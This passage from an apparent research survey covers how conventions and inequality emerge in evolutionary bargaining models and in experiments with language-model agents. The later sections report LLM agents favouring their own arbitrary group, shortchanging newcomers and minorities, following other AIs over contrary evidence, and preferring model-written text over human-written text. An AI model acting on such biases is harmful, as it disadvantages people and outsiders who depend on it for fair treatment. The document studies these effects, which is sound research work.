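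Games test self-interest better when the profitable action differs from the expected one. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in environmental policy games. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for all four agents to choose pollution-friendly actions, but not for all four to choose green ones. When the prompts described each role's motives, the four small open models tested almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when shown the full payoff table. When the prompts showed the payoffs but left out those descriptions, Qwen-32B reached it in 90 per cent of runs and Qwen-7B in 65 per cent, while Llama and Mistral never did.

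In the scenarios where green behaviour was the equilibrium, removing the role descriptions and showing the payoffs had the opposite effect on Qwen-32B. Without role descriptions, its agents reached an equilibrium 96 per cent of the time when the payoff table was hidden, but only 17 per cent when it was shown, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model had simply started to follow its payoffs. The table seems to have changed how the models interpreted the situation more than it helped them calculate. However, the games lasted only one round, so the agents had no chance to learn from their earnings.

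Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer commercial models in a ten-round game. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool each round. If the pool fell short of 120 units, each player had a probability p of losing whatever it had kept. If every player contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

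Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. The standard prompt did not state a goal and hinted at an equal split, but removing its moral language changed little. Telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most of the zero-risk payments. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify which strategy earned more but still paid the same amount.

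The agents also did not adapt well to their partners. When five scripted players always contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, so the best choice was to contribute nothing too. None of the models did so consistently.

### What remains of the evolutionary models

Changing the payoffs may not change the behaviour of a model that pays the same share at every level of risk. Such a model does not fit the assumption in replicator dynamics that agents shift towards whatever earns more. This assumption causes little error in naming games, because copying others also earns more. In a Prisoner's Dilemma or a pricing game, copying others can earn less, so a prediction based on the payoff table alone could be badly wrong.

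Flint and colleagues' choice records suggest a remedy. Their equation uses measured probabilities of moving from one history to another instead of payoffs, but stable points and basins of attraction mean the same as before. However, the measurements hold only for one model and one prompt. If a role description can change behaviour as much as it did in the environmental games, a developer who adds one has to measure the probabilities again.

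Payoffs can also change a population through outside selection. If companies keep the agents that earn most and replace the rest, high earners spread even when no single agent responds to its earnings. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection among their five models. In a population of six, all in one group, the model that contributed least did best, and groups succeeded less often. All players in a group face the same risk, so whoever contributes less ends up with more. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk, because its groups reached the target more often. If p is 0.9, six agents that contribute 20 each keep 20, whereas six that contribute 18 each miss the target and keep 2.2 on average. The evolutionary equations suit this kind of selection better, but they then predict which models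 people will keep using rather than how a given model learns.

### Names that harm nobody

In the naming games, agents earn the same payoff for matching on any word, even in pairs such as "Black" and "White" or "his" and "her". A group that settles on "his" has shown a bias in its choice of words, but each agent earns as many points as it would have with "her", and nobody outside the game is harmed. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out that any of their ten letters is an acceptable outcome, and *Indirect tipping* acknowledges that it covers only conventions with equal payoffs.

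The experiments therefore cannot show how agents choose when one convention would give some of them less or harm outsiders. The habits that moved Llama 3.1 from Q to M might lead a group to a harmful convention just as easily, or the models might avoid it, as they avoided the polluting equilibrium when they had roles to play. To find out, an experimenter would have to let groups form conventions over many meetings, as in these experiments, but give them options that leave different parties worse off.

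## How group labels produce unequal shares

In bargaining models, unlike in the naming games, the convention agents adopt affects who ends up worse off. Two groups with the same abilities and learning rules, distinguished only by a visible label, can settle into a pattern in which one regularly gets more than the other.

### Dividing ten units

The standard model is the *Nash demand game*, named after the mathematician John Nash. Two agents divide a resource, and each asks for an amount without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to no more than the resource, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, uses a resource of ten units and demands of 3, 5 and 7:

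| | Ask for 3 | Ask for 5 | Ask for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Ask for 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Ask for 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each agent sticks to one demand, the equilibria are the three cells in which the demands add up to ten. In those cells, an agent that asks for more gets nothing, and one that asks for less gets less.

Suppose first that the agents have no labels. Let l be the share of the population asking for 3 and h the share asking for 7. On average, an agent that asks for 3 gets 3, one that asks for 5 gets 5(1 − h), and one that asks for 7 gets 7l.

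If nearly everyone asks for 5, an agent that asks for 5 earns about 5, while one that asks for 3 earns 3 and one that asks for 7 earns almost nothing. The equal split is therefore evolutionarily stable. Neither of the other demands is stable when everyone makes it. If everyone asks for 3, a newcomer that asks for 7 gets 7. If everyone asks for 7, a newcomer that asks for 3 gets 3, while the others get nothing when they meet each other.

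A mixture of high and low demands can last, however. If nobody asks for 5, the other two demands earn the same when 3/7 of the population asks for 3 and 4/7 asks for 7. Everyone then averages 3, instead of the 5 they would get if all asked for 5. The difference is wasted: two agents asking for 7 meet in 16 of every 49 encounters and lose all ten units, and two agents asking for 3 meet in 9 of every 49 and leave four units unclaimed. A newcomer that asks for 5 succeeds only with the agents asking for 3, so it averages about 2.1 and dies out.

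In an equal split both agents do the same thing, so it works for any pair in an unlabelled population. If the other agents keep to the 3:4 mixture, asking for 5 becomes the best demand once more than 30 per cent of the population does it. This helps to explain why most starting points led to equal division in Skyrms's bargaining game without signals. O'Connor also cites Sugden, who showed that asking for half is the only single demand that is evolutionarily stable, and the economist Peyton Young, who showed that if agents keep making rare mistakes, a population spends nearly all its time at the equal split in the long run. People playing the game in laboratories also ask for half almost every time.

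### Adding two meaningless tags

Now suppose that half the agents carry a blue tag and half a yellow one. A tag is a visible group label with no bearing on ability or payoff, but it lets an agent ask for one amount from partners with its own tag and a different amount from others. Meetings between agents of the same colour work as before. In a mixed meeting, one side is blue and the other yellow, so the two sides can follow different rules without conflict.

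Meetings between blue and yellow agents have three stable outcomes: both ask for 5; blue agents ask for 7 and yellow agents for 3; or blue agents ask for 3 and yellow agents for 7. The two unequal outcomes are *discriminatory conventions*, equilibria in which agents with one tag regularly get more than agents with another.

If all blue agents ask for 7, a yellow agent that asks for 5 gets nothing, whereas it would get 3 by asking for 3. Asking for 5 would pay more only if fewer than two fifths of blue agents asked for 7. Blue agents have no reason to ask for less while yellow agents accept 3. If a share r of yellow agents insists on 5, a blue agent that asks for 7 averages 7(1 − r), while one that asks for 5 always gets 5. Blue agents therefore do better to ask for 5 once r exceeds 2/7 (about 29 per cent). Until they change, each yellow agent that asks for 5 loses 3 every time it meets a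 blue agent.

A yellow agent gets 3 under this convention, the same as every agent averages in the wasteful mixture. The convention saves the four units that the mixture loses per meeting, and the blue agent gets all four. Tags thus solve a coordination problem, but they can give one group the whole benefit.

### Axtell, Epstein and Young's simulations

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) showed how such conventions could arise by chance. They simulated 50 agents tagged dark and 50 tagged light, which met in random pairs and asked for 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Each agent's memory held its partners' tags and demands from 20 meetings. An agent usually made the demand that would have earned the most against past partners with the same tag as its current one, but with probability 0.2 it chose at random. A third of those random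 choices were the best reply anyway, so agents departed from it about 13 per cent of the time.

On the ten-unit scale, a light agent that remembers ten dark partners, half of whom asked for 7, expects only 2.5 from asking for 5, so it asks for 3. A dark agent that remembers eight light partners asking for 3 and two asking for 5 expects 5.6 from asking for 7, so it asks for 7. Each demand adds to the other side's memory of such behaviour, so a chance run of similar demands can become a lasting expectation.

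Axtell and colleagues described four runs with different random starts. After 150 rounds, one had come close to equal division both within and between the groups. In another, the groups treated each other equally, but the light agents were still in the wasteful mixture among themselves, which the paper calls a *fractious* state. In a third, after 225 rounds, agents split equally within their own group, but dark agents took 70 per cent when dividing with light ones. In the last, after 260 rounds, dark agents dominated light agents and divided equally with one another, while the light agents remained fractious among themselves. The runs show that these outcomes are possible, but four runs are too few to give more than a rough idea of how often each occurs.

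Axtell and colleagues report that in the very long run, equal division within and between groups is the only state that remains likely when errors are rare, memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length. This may be because a discriminatory convention is easier to overturn than an equal one. In the ten-unit game, yellow agents can overturn a discriminatory convention if 29 per cent of them ask for 5. Overturning the equal split takes at least 40 per cent of one group asking for 7, because below that share their partners do better to keep asking for 5.

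The wait can be long, though. In a group of only ten unlabelled agents with a memory of 13 meetings and an error rate of 10 per cent, moving from the fractious state to the equal split took more than 100,000 rounds on average. This time grew exponentially with memory and group size. Discriminatory conventions lasted even longer. With ten agents of each colour, the switch to equality was so rare that the researchers could not study it systematically. They note that people never have a million bargaining encounters each. Programs might, but because the time grows exponentially, the switch would soon take too long for them too as memory or group size increased.

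### Does inequality emerge or only persist?

Later researchers have found discriminatory conventions in many related models, including one by Poza and others in which agents bargained only with neighbours on a grid. Sometimes different norms persisted in different parts of the grid.

*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) changed how the agents learn and reached a more qualified conclusion. Instead of remembering their partners' demands, the agents kept a score for each possible demand based on the profits it had brought them, with older profits counting for less. They chose demands with higher scores more often. If one group already leaned towards asking for 70 per cent, the discriminatory convention took hold and lasted, but it never emerged from unbiased starting points. Weisbuch therefore suggests that bargaining strengthens and preserves discrimination that began in some other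 way, such as through war or invasion. The fractious state did not appear either, and Weisbuch attributes its presence in the earlier model to that model's constant rate of random choices.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a neutral start. Weisbuch drew the initial scores of 100 agents per group from a range centred on the same values for every demand, so individual differences largely averaged out. Simulations of the replicator dynamics usually draw the shares of a whole group at random, so many runs start out biased in one direction. The learning rule also matters. In some of Weisbuch's runs everyone ended up asking for 30 per cent, which shows that these agents could stop exploring before they found an obvious improvement.

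Both rules have counterparts among AI agents. A language model that reads a record of its partners' moves resembles Axtell and colleagues' agents, whereas a reinforcement-learning program that sees only its own rewards is closer to Weisbuch's.

Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, estimated how often unfair outcomes evolve when agents must produce the resource before dividing it. Each agent shirks, works or toils, which leaves it 6, 5 or 4 units' worth of free time. A project succeeds if both agents work or if a toiler makes up for a shirker, and it yields ten units, of which each agent asks for 4, 5 or 6. The researchers ran the replicator dynamics for two groups from 100 million random starting points:

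| Outcome between the groups | Share of starting points |
|---|---|
| Equal work, equal pay | 20.0% |
| One group works less and gets less | 11.4% |
| Equal work, unequal pay | 16.6% |
| One group works less, equal pay | 33.4% |
| One group works less and gets more | 18.6% |

Rewards do not match effort in the last three rows, which make up about 69 per cent of the total. In a single population without labels, equal work for equal pay evolved 60 per cent of the time. When agents could base their demands on how hard their partner had worked, the share of unfair outcomes between groups fell only to 56 per cent.

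These figures do not apply to the plain demand game. The production game has nine stable outcomes between groups, counting mirror images separately, and only three of them match reward to effort. Choosing among the nine at random would give an unfair result 67 per cent of the time, close to what Cochran and O'Connor found, so the high rate comes largely from the number of unfair outcomes available. The rate fell to 49 per cent in a different type of simulation, where ten agents with a memory of ten meetings responded to their partners' past behaviour. Larger populations in that simulation reached equal work and equal reward more often.

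In her lecture *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor (2025) nevertheless called inequity the more likely result of cultural evolution. One reason she gave is that agents need only recognise categories, treat them differently and learn from experience for it to emerge. Another is that real groups are seldom as evenly matched as the blue and yellow agents. O'Connor (2017) argues in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity* that such models show which common conditions are enough to produce inequity, whether or not those conditions caused any actual case. Removing today's causes of inequity might therefore leave others that would produce it again.

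### Better fallbacks

Groups can differ in what their members get if bargaining fails, which economists call the *disagreement point*. So far it has been zero for everyone. Nash treated it as a measure of power, because an agent that can threaten to make failure worse for its partner can bargain from a stronger position. It can also reflect circumstances. For example, a software agent with a second supplier loses less when a deal falls through.

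Suppose that blue agents get 2 when bargaining fails and yellow agents still get nothing. A blue agent that asks for 5 averages 5(1 − h) + 2h, where h is the share of yellow agents asking for 7. Asking for 3 guarantees 3, so it is the better choice only if h exceeds two thirds. A yellow agent does better to ask for 3 once more than two fifths of blue agents ask for 7. If blue agents get 3 or more when bargaining fails, they never gain by asking for 3. Yellow agents therefore learn to ask for 3 in conditions where blue agents would keep asking for more.

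Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, found that the group with the better fallback if bargaining failed got the larger share more often, and that this advantage grew with the difference in power. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, extended this to groups in which only some members are powerful. Agents who bargain with the powerful members learn to accommodate them and then accommodate everyone with the same label, so a few powerful members can benefit the whole group.

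A better fallback does not guarantee a better share, because chance can still favour the weaker group early on. However, O'Connor describes a version of the model in which winning a larger share improves a group's later fallback, and there one group always gained a lasting advantage. She also acknowledges that differences in fallback leave out much of what power means. Agents in these models bargain freely and learn from the results, unlike the colonised and enslaved people whose treatment the philosopher Charles Mills described in *The Racial Contract*.

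### Small groups and fast learners

Being in a minority can also be a disadvantage. In a population of 90 blue and 10 yellow agents who meet at random, a yellow agent meets a blue one in 90 of every 99 encounters, while a blue agent meets a yellow one in only 10 of every 99. Yellow agents therefore gain experience of the other group nine times as fast. If they learn to ask for little before the blue agents have changed much, the blue agents can later learn to take advantage of this.

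Biologists call the benefit of adapting slowly the *Red King effect*, in contrast to the Red Queen hypothesis, under which fast-evolving species have the advantage. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. The philosopher Justin Bruner first applied the idea to majorities and minorities.

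The effect depends on what quick learners learn first. O'Connor's agents began with random demands, so a minority's early partners were about equally likely to ask for a low, middle or high amount. The table shows the average payoff from each reply and the group whose prospects improved in her simulations as the minority shrank.

| Low and high demands | Ask low | Ask for 5 | Ask high | Group that gained |
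|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Majority |
| 4 and 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Majority |
| 3 and 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2 and 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority |
| 1 and 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Minority |

The advantage switches between the minority and the majority when high demands begin to yield more than low ones, but the effect is not symmetrical. With demands of 2 and 8, the equal split was always the most common outcome, so minorities gained little. With demands of 4.5 and 5.5, the majority was almost certain to take the larger share in some settings. The Red King effect is therefore strongest when the two shares differ least, in this case by only one unit.

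Other factors can make group size matter more. When O'Connor's agents valued each extra unit less than the last, small certain gains became more attractive, and minorities lost out even with demands of 2 and 8. Suspicion of strangers had a similar effect. In one set of runs with a 90 per cent majority and a high demand of 7, the majority's chance of ending up with the larger share rose from 20 per cent to about 85 per cent as agents became more likely to ask for 7 at their first meeting with the other group.

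Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, accept that the Red King effect is possible but think she overstates its importance. They argue that group size alone does not produce inequality, since slightly different payoffs can favour the minority. They also point out that minorities have often oppressed majorities, as under apartheid, and find power and historical precedent more plausible explanations for most real cases. The effect also depends on the learning rule. According to O'Connor, Bruner did not find it when agents switched to the current best reply at a rate unrelated to how much they would gain. However, she also cites an experiment with people, by Mohseni and others, in which smaller groups tended to end up with less.

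Other differences between groups can produce unequal shares even when the groups are the same size. O'Connor reports that, in a model by Young, a group with longer memories changed its demands less often and gained as a result. If one company's agents keep a longer record than another's, this seemingly technical difference could affect how they divide a surplus.

### Ownership and who gives way

Labels can also decide who gives way in a conflict. In Skyrms's Hawk-Dove game, a contest over a resource, the rule that owners fight and intruders yield raises the average payoff from 1.33 to 2.5.

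The rule works because it gives the two agents different roles, and almost any difference would do. In *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) quote the biologist Ilan Eshel's remark that priority for whoever has the longer thumb would prevent fights just as well as priority for owners. Maynard Smith and fellow biologist Geoffrey Parker suggested in 1976 that respect for owners is more common in nature than the opposite rule because a territory is often worth slightly more to its owner. For example, the owner already knows where the food is.

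When the roles are fixed by group, the same group always gets the smaller share. If blue agents always fight yellow ones and yellow agents always yield, a blue agent gets 4 in every mixed meeting and a yellow agent gets 1. Their combined payoff nearly doubles, from 2.67 to 5, but the yellow agents are worse off than they were without any rule. A yellow agent still has no reason to resist alone, because fighting a blue agent would earn it nothing.

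Evolution also does not reliably select the label that prevents the most conflict. Watkins and Smead simulated a similar game in which agents could base their roles on one of two genders, one of three eye colours or relative height. With evenly sized groups, two random agents differ in gender half the time and in eye colour two thirds of the time, but always differ in height. Yet 25 per cent of 1,000 random starts led to roles based on height, compared with 45 per cent for eye colour and 30 per cent for gender. Roles based on height would also make the shortest agent yield to everyone. Random numbers drawn anew for each meeting would distinguish every pair just as well and give each agent the better role about half the time.

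### Turn-taking, fairness and resistance

People who meet repeatedly often find such a solution without help. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, had pairs of online participants steer towards one of two targets in each of 50 or 60 rounds. One target paid 1 cent and the other paid 2 or 4 cents, but if both players went to the same one, neither got anything. With prizes of 1 and 4 cents, players who chose independently at random would average 0.8 cents a round each in equilibrium, while players who took turns would average 2.5.

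When players could see each other move and change course, pairs earned 84 per cent of the possible total, compared with about 70 per cent when they had to commit in advance. With the larger prize, they also shared it more evenly. On a scale from 0, where one player always won it, to 1, where both won it equally often, pairs that could change course averaged 0.69 and the others 0.51. These results are less encouraging for large populations, where an agent may never meet the same partner again and so cannot rely on taking turns.

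A dislike of inequality can also help agents reach the equal split. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell (2026) simulated pairs of agents that played 50 rounds of the demand game with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own payoff, while inequity-averse agents valued an outcome at their own payoff minus a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs. Each agent learned from how often its partner had made each demand.

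Inequity aversion makes an agent slower to give in. Suppose a partner asks for 7.5 with probability h and for 5 otherwise. A selfish agent settles for 2.5 once its expected payoff from asking for 5, which is 5(1 − h), falls below 2.5. This happens when h exceeds 0.5. For an inequity-averse agent, settling is worth 1.25 if the partner asks for 7.5 and 1.875 if the partner asks for 5, so the agent keeps asking for 5 until h exceeds about 0.71.

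Pairs of selfish agents reached the equal split in 82 per cent of runs, and inequity-averse pairs did so in 95 per cent. The averse pairs also settled in about three rounds instead of six, and so wasted less. These are the average amounts of the resource that an agent received over 50 rounds:

| | Selfish partner | Inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | 228 | 223 |
| **Inequity-averse agent** | 236 | 234 |

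The inequity-averse agent does better with either partner, so under the replicator dynamics its type takes over any population that includes it. Disliking inequality can therefore increase an agent's material payoff. But the agents had no group tags, so the simulations do not show how well this aversion would protect a group facing an established discriminatory convention.

Deliberate resistance may also overturn established conventions. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) argue that people depart from a convention mainly when a different one would suit their group better, as in strikes and protests, whereas most evolutionary models treat departures as random errors. They cite a laboratory study by Lim and Neary in which participants departed from their best reply about 21 per cent of the time when that reply followed the convention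 they liked less, but only 2 per cent when it followed the one they preferred.

In their game, rich and poor agents must agree on an unequal or an equal contract. With the numbers used above, the unequal contract pays the rich agent 7 and the poor agent 3, the equal one pays both 5, and a mismatch pays both nothing. Rich agents do better to abandon the unequal contract once more than 58 per cent of poor agents insist on the equal one, because 5r then exceeds 7(1 − r), where r is the share of poor agents insisting. Rich agents can overturn the equal contract if more than 63 per cent of them insist on the unequal one.

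If the groups are the same size, the equal convention is slightly harder to overturn than the unequal one. But if there are 20 rich agents and 80 poor ones, ending the unequal convention takes 47 poor agents refusing it at the same time, while ending the equal one takes 13 rich agents. When each agent decides independently, 13 simultaneous refusals are far more likely than 47. Hwang and colleagues show that unequal and even wasteful conventions can persist for this reason if the disadvantaged group is large enough. Agents could resist more effectively if they coordinated, but in the model they can't.

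A discriminatory convention was easier to overturn in the demand game, where it took only 29 per cent of yellow agents, than in the contract game. This is because a blue agent that asks for 5 in the demand game gets it from every yellow agent, including those that still ask for 3, whereas a rich agent that offers equal terms in the contract game gets nothing from a poor agent that still expects unequal ones. A bargaining system that accepts any two compatible demands is therefore easier to reform than one that requires an exact match.

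### What a designer can change

Someone who builds both the agents and the system they bargain in controls many of these conditions. Hiding the tags is the most direct step, since agents cannot discriminate by a label they do not see. The population then behaves like the unlabelled one, which usually reaches the equal split but can still get stuck in the wasteful mixture. Letting agents change their tags also helps. O'Connor describes models by Popa and others in which discriminatory conventions collapse because agents in the worse-off group adopt the other tag. Making tags harder to read had a similar but weaker effect. Freely chosen messages have a similar advantage over fixed tags, and in Skyrms's bargaining game they made equal division much more likely.

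Such a designer can also set what agents get when a deal fails, how much they remember, how often they try something new and whether their reward takes inequality into account. The designer can even use a shared random signal to assign roles afresh in each meeting. A company that supplies only some of the agents has few of these options. If it reprogrammed one yellow agent to insist on 5, that agent would just lose 3 in every meeting with a blue agent, so the company would have to change enough agents to reach the threshold. Nobody can predict from the payoffs alone which group chance will favour. Agents can also pick up biases about real social groups from their training, and a newly invented tag would not reveal those biases.

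When the groups are evenly matched, the winner is as arbitrary as the side of the road people drive on. The effect is substantive, because each yellow agent gets 3 when an available equilibrium would give it 5. Power or group size can make the winner less arbitrary without changing that loss. If a better fallback let blue agents win nine out of ten discriminatory conventions, the entropy of which group wins would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, but a yellow agent on the losing side would still get two units less in every meeting.

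## Favouritism and exclusion among language models

In the bargaining models, a tag matters only because agents use it to predict how much a partner will demand. But people respond to group labels even when the labels carry no information. Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel assigned people to meaningless groups and asked them to divide rewards between other participants. They tended to favour their own group, although they gained nothing by it. Researchers have since run similar *minimal-group experiments* with language models to test whether a label alone makes agents favour their own group.

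### Labels, history and the cost of giving

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents running the same model, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log of these gifts that showed everyone's group.

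Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other, so an even split scores 0 and giving everything to its own group scores 10. The *label effect* is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees the group labels but has no log. The *history effect* is the extra favouritism it shows when it can also read the log.

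In the version of the task without a stake, the agent had to give away all ten points and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing whatever it chose. In the version with a stake, it could keep points for itself, so giving any away reduced its own total.

| Model | Label, costless | Label, with stake | History, costless | History, with stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
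| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents lost nothing by giving, the label alone pushed some models close to maximum favouritism, so history could add little. When agents could keep points, the label effect shrank in every model where it had been large, and history became the main source of favouritism. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. It grew with the number of rounds, though GPT-5.6 Terra reached its ceiling after only two.

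The label effect fell partly because agents kept points for themselves, and an agent that keeps seven of its ten points cannot score above 3. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. In one test of the prompt's wording, they kept about four and showed a label effect of about 2.6, so they divided the other six into roughly 4.3 and 1.7. The label still influenced their gifts but no longer produced all-or-nothing splits. Part of the history effect likewise comes from generosity, since agents with a log kept fewer than three points on nearly every model.

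Agents also favoured candidates who had the right label but had never taken part in the rounds. When Chen hid the labels and gave the familiar candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Without labels, then, agents were favouring individuals they recognised.

### Agents copy what their group did

To find out what agents learn from the log, Chen replaced it with scripted histories. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows the resulting favouritism when agents could keep points and saw the candidates' names but not their labels.

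| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

In every model Chen tested, agents showed almost no favouritism after a history of equal sharing, and they favoured the other group when that had been the norm. A fixed loyalty to their own group would not reverse in this way. The agents were copying what they had seen their group do.

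An individual's past behaviour could override the group pattern. In another script, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the candidate from their own group.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost evenly when groups formed freely, and Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra showed favouritism after reading a polarised script, because of how other agents behaved in it. Its favouritism was 4.96 when the script showed only what others had given, and 0.23 when it showed only what Astra had given.

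The norm in a freely formed group of Astra agents therefore seems to come from their opening moves. An agent with no history to copy splits evenly, and the others see the even split and keep splitting evenly. The model's habits determine the outcome before chance can, much as groups running the same model kept arriving at the same letter in the naming games. An Astra agent that looks fair among its own copies may start taking sides if it joins agents that already do. It is less certain that a whole society of Astra agents would maintain a polarised norm, since Chen measured single decisions after the script.

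Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group when the group favoured outsiders, but hardly at all when the group favoured its own members. It therefore seems to have some reluctance to take sides that seeing the group's norm does not remove.

### Who loses when agents take sides

Mutual favouritism need not leave anyone with fewer points. In each costless round with two groups of four, the agents hand out 80 points in total. Each group receives 40 whether all agents split their points evenly between the groups or give them all to their own group.

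The result changes with groups of three and nine, a division that Chen also tested. Every agent still chooses between one member of each group, so if agents split their choices evenly, each group receives half of the 120 points. Members of the small group then average 20 points and members of the large group 6.7. Under complete favouritism, both groups average 10, so favouritism halves the minority's average, although it makes no difference to average points when the groups are the same size.

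Newcomers did badly even when the groups were equal. After an agent changed groups, the stronger models gave about nine points to an established member and one to the newcomer. Few agents chose to move in any case. When Chen made one group richer and let agents join it free of charge, eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10 per cent of the offers. When the richest other group invited them, 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents moved, but almost no GPT-5.6 Terra agents did.

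Chen also tested whether copying predicts how agents respond to betrayal. Two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along with them. On 12 of the 15 models, the victim then gave much less even to members who had not taken part, and most models kept eight or nine of their ten points. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored giving better than an apology or the return of the points. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group was later 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.9 after repayment, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after no response. This fits the idea that agents look to the group's collective behaviour. Contrary to one prediction, however, when a member won a prize and shared it, agents treated that member differently but not the group as a whole.

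### Humans as the outgroup

The group boundary between AI agents and humans exists outside the laboratory. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 64 agents running GPT-4o mini chose among thirteen ways of dividing points between two recipients. In one version, the first option gave 19 points to the agent's own side and took 14 from the other, while the seventh took two from each. When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was close to the seventh option. When they came from different groups of AI agents, the average was 2.84. In two other versions, where favouring one side took more points from the other, the averages were 4.17 and 4.67.

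When the prompt stated that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. The average choice was between 6.7 and 7 in all three versions, about the same as within a group. Favouritism returned only when the researchers led the agents to doubt that the other group was human.

The experiment therefore gives no evidence that agents disfavour people they believe are human. It does suggest that their restraint depends on this belief, which may be wrong, for example when a customer writes through an automated interface. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the agents lost nothing by their choices. The prompts also gave each agent the profile of a middle-school pupil, so it is unclear whether the agents saw themselves as AIs facing humans.

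Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoided this role-playing. They gave 12 open models questions with a single right answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. They then counted how often a model abandoned its own answer for the group's:

| Who gave the wrong answer | Share of trials in which the model followed |
|---|---|
| Peers without a label | 13.3% |
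| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

Models followed other AIs more often than unlabelled peers. They followed humans slightly less often than unlabelled peers, but this difference was not statistically significant. Models may make an exception for humans. Alternatively, as Soffer and colleagues point out, models may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, which would make the unlabelled and human conditions nearly the same. The meaningless colours produced a larger gap than the division between AI and humans.

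When a lone outsider gave the right answer, the models agreed with their own mistaken group more often, with the rate rising from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent averaged over several kinds of group. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, most of these effects shrank and were no longer significant. Tests that require an immediate answer may therefore overstate how much labels influence agents that reason first.

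### A preference for text written by models

Agents can also disadvantage people without knowing who is human. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models took turns as writer and as chooser, and each pair of descriptions appeared in both orders. Research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what.

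| Item and writer | Models choosing the model's text | People choosing the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human comparison is weak because it rests on 13 people, with only six for each kind of item. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Some strongly favoured whichever text came first, as Llama 3.1 did in 73 per cent of product comparisons. Showing both orders balances this position bias but pulls the results towards 50 per cent, which may hide part of the preference.

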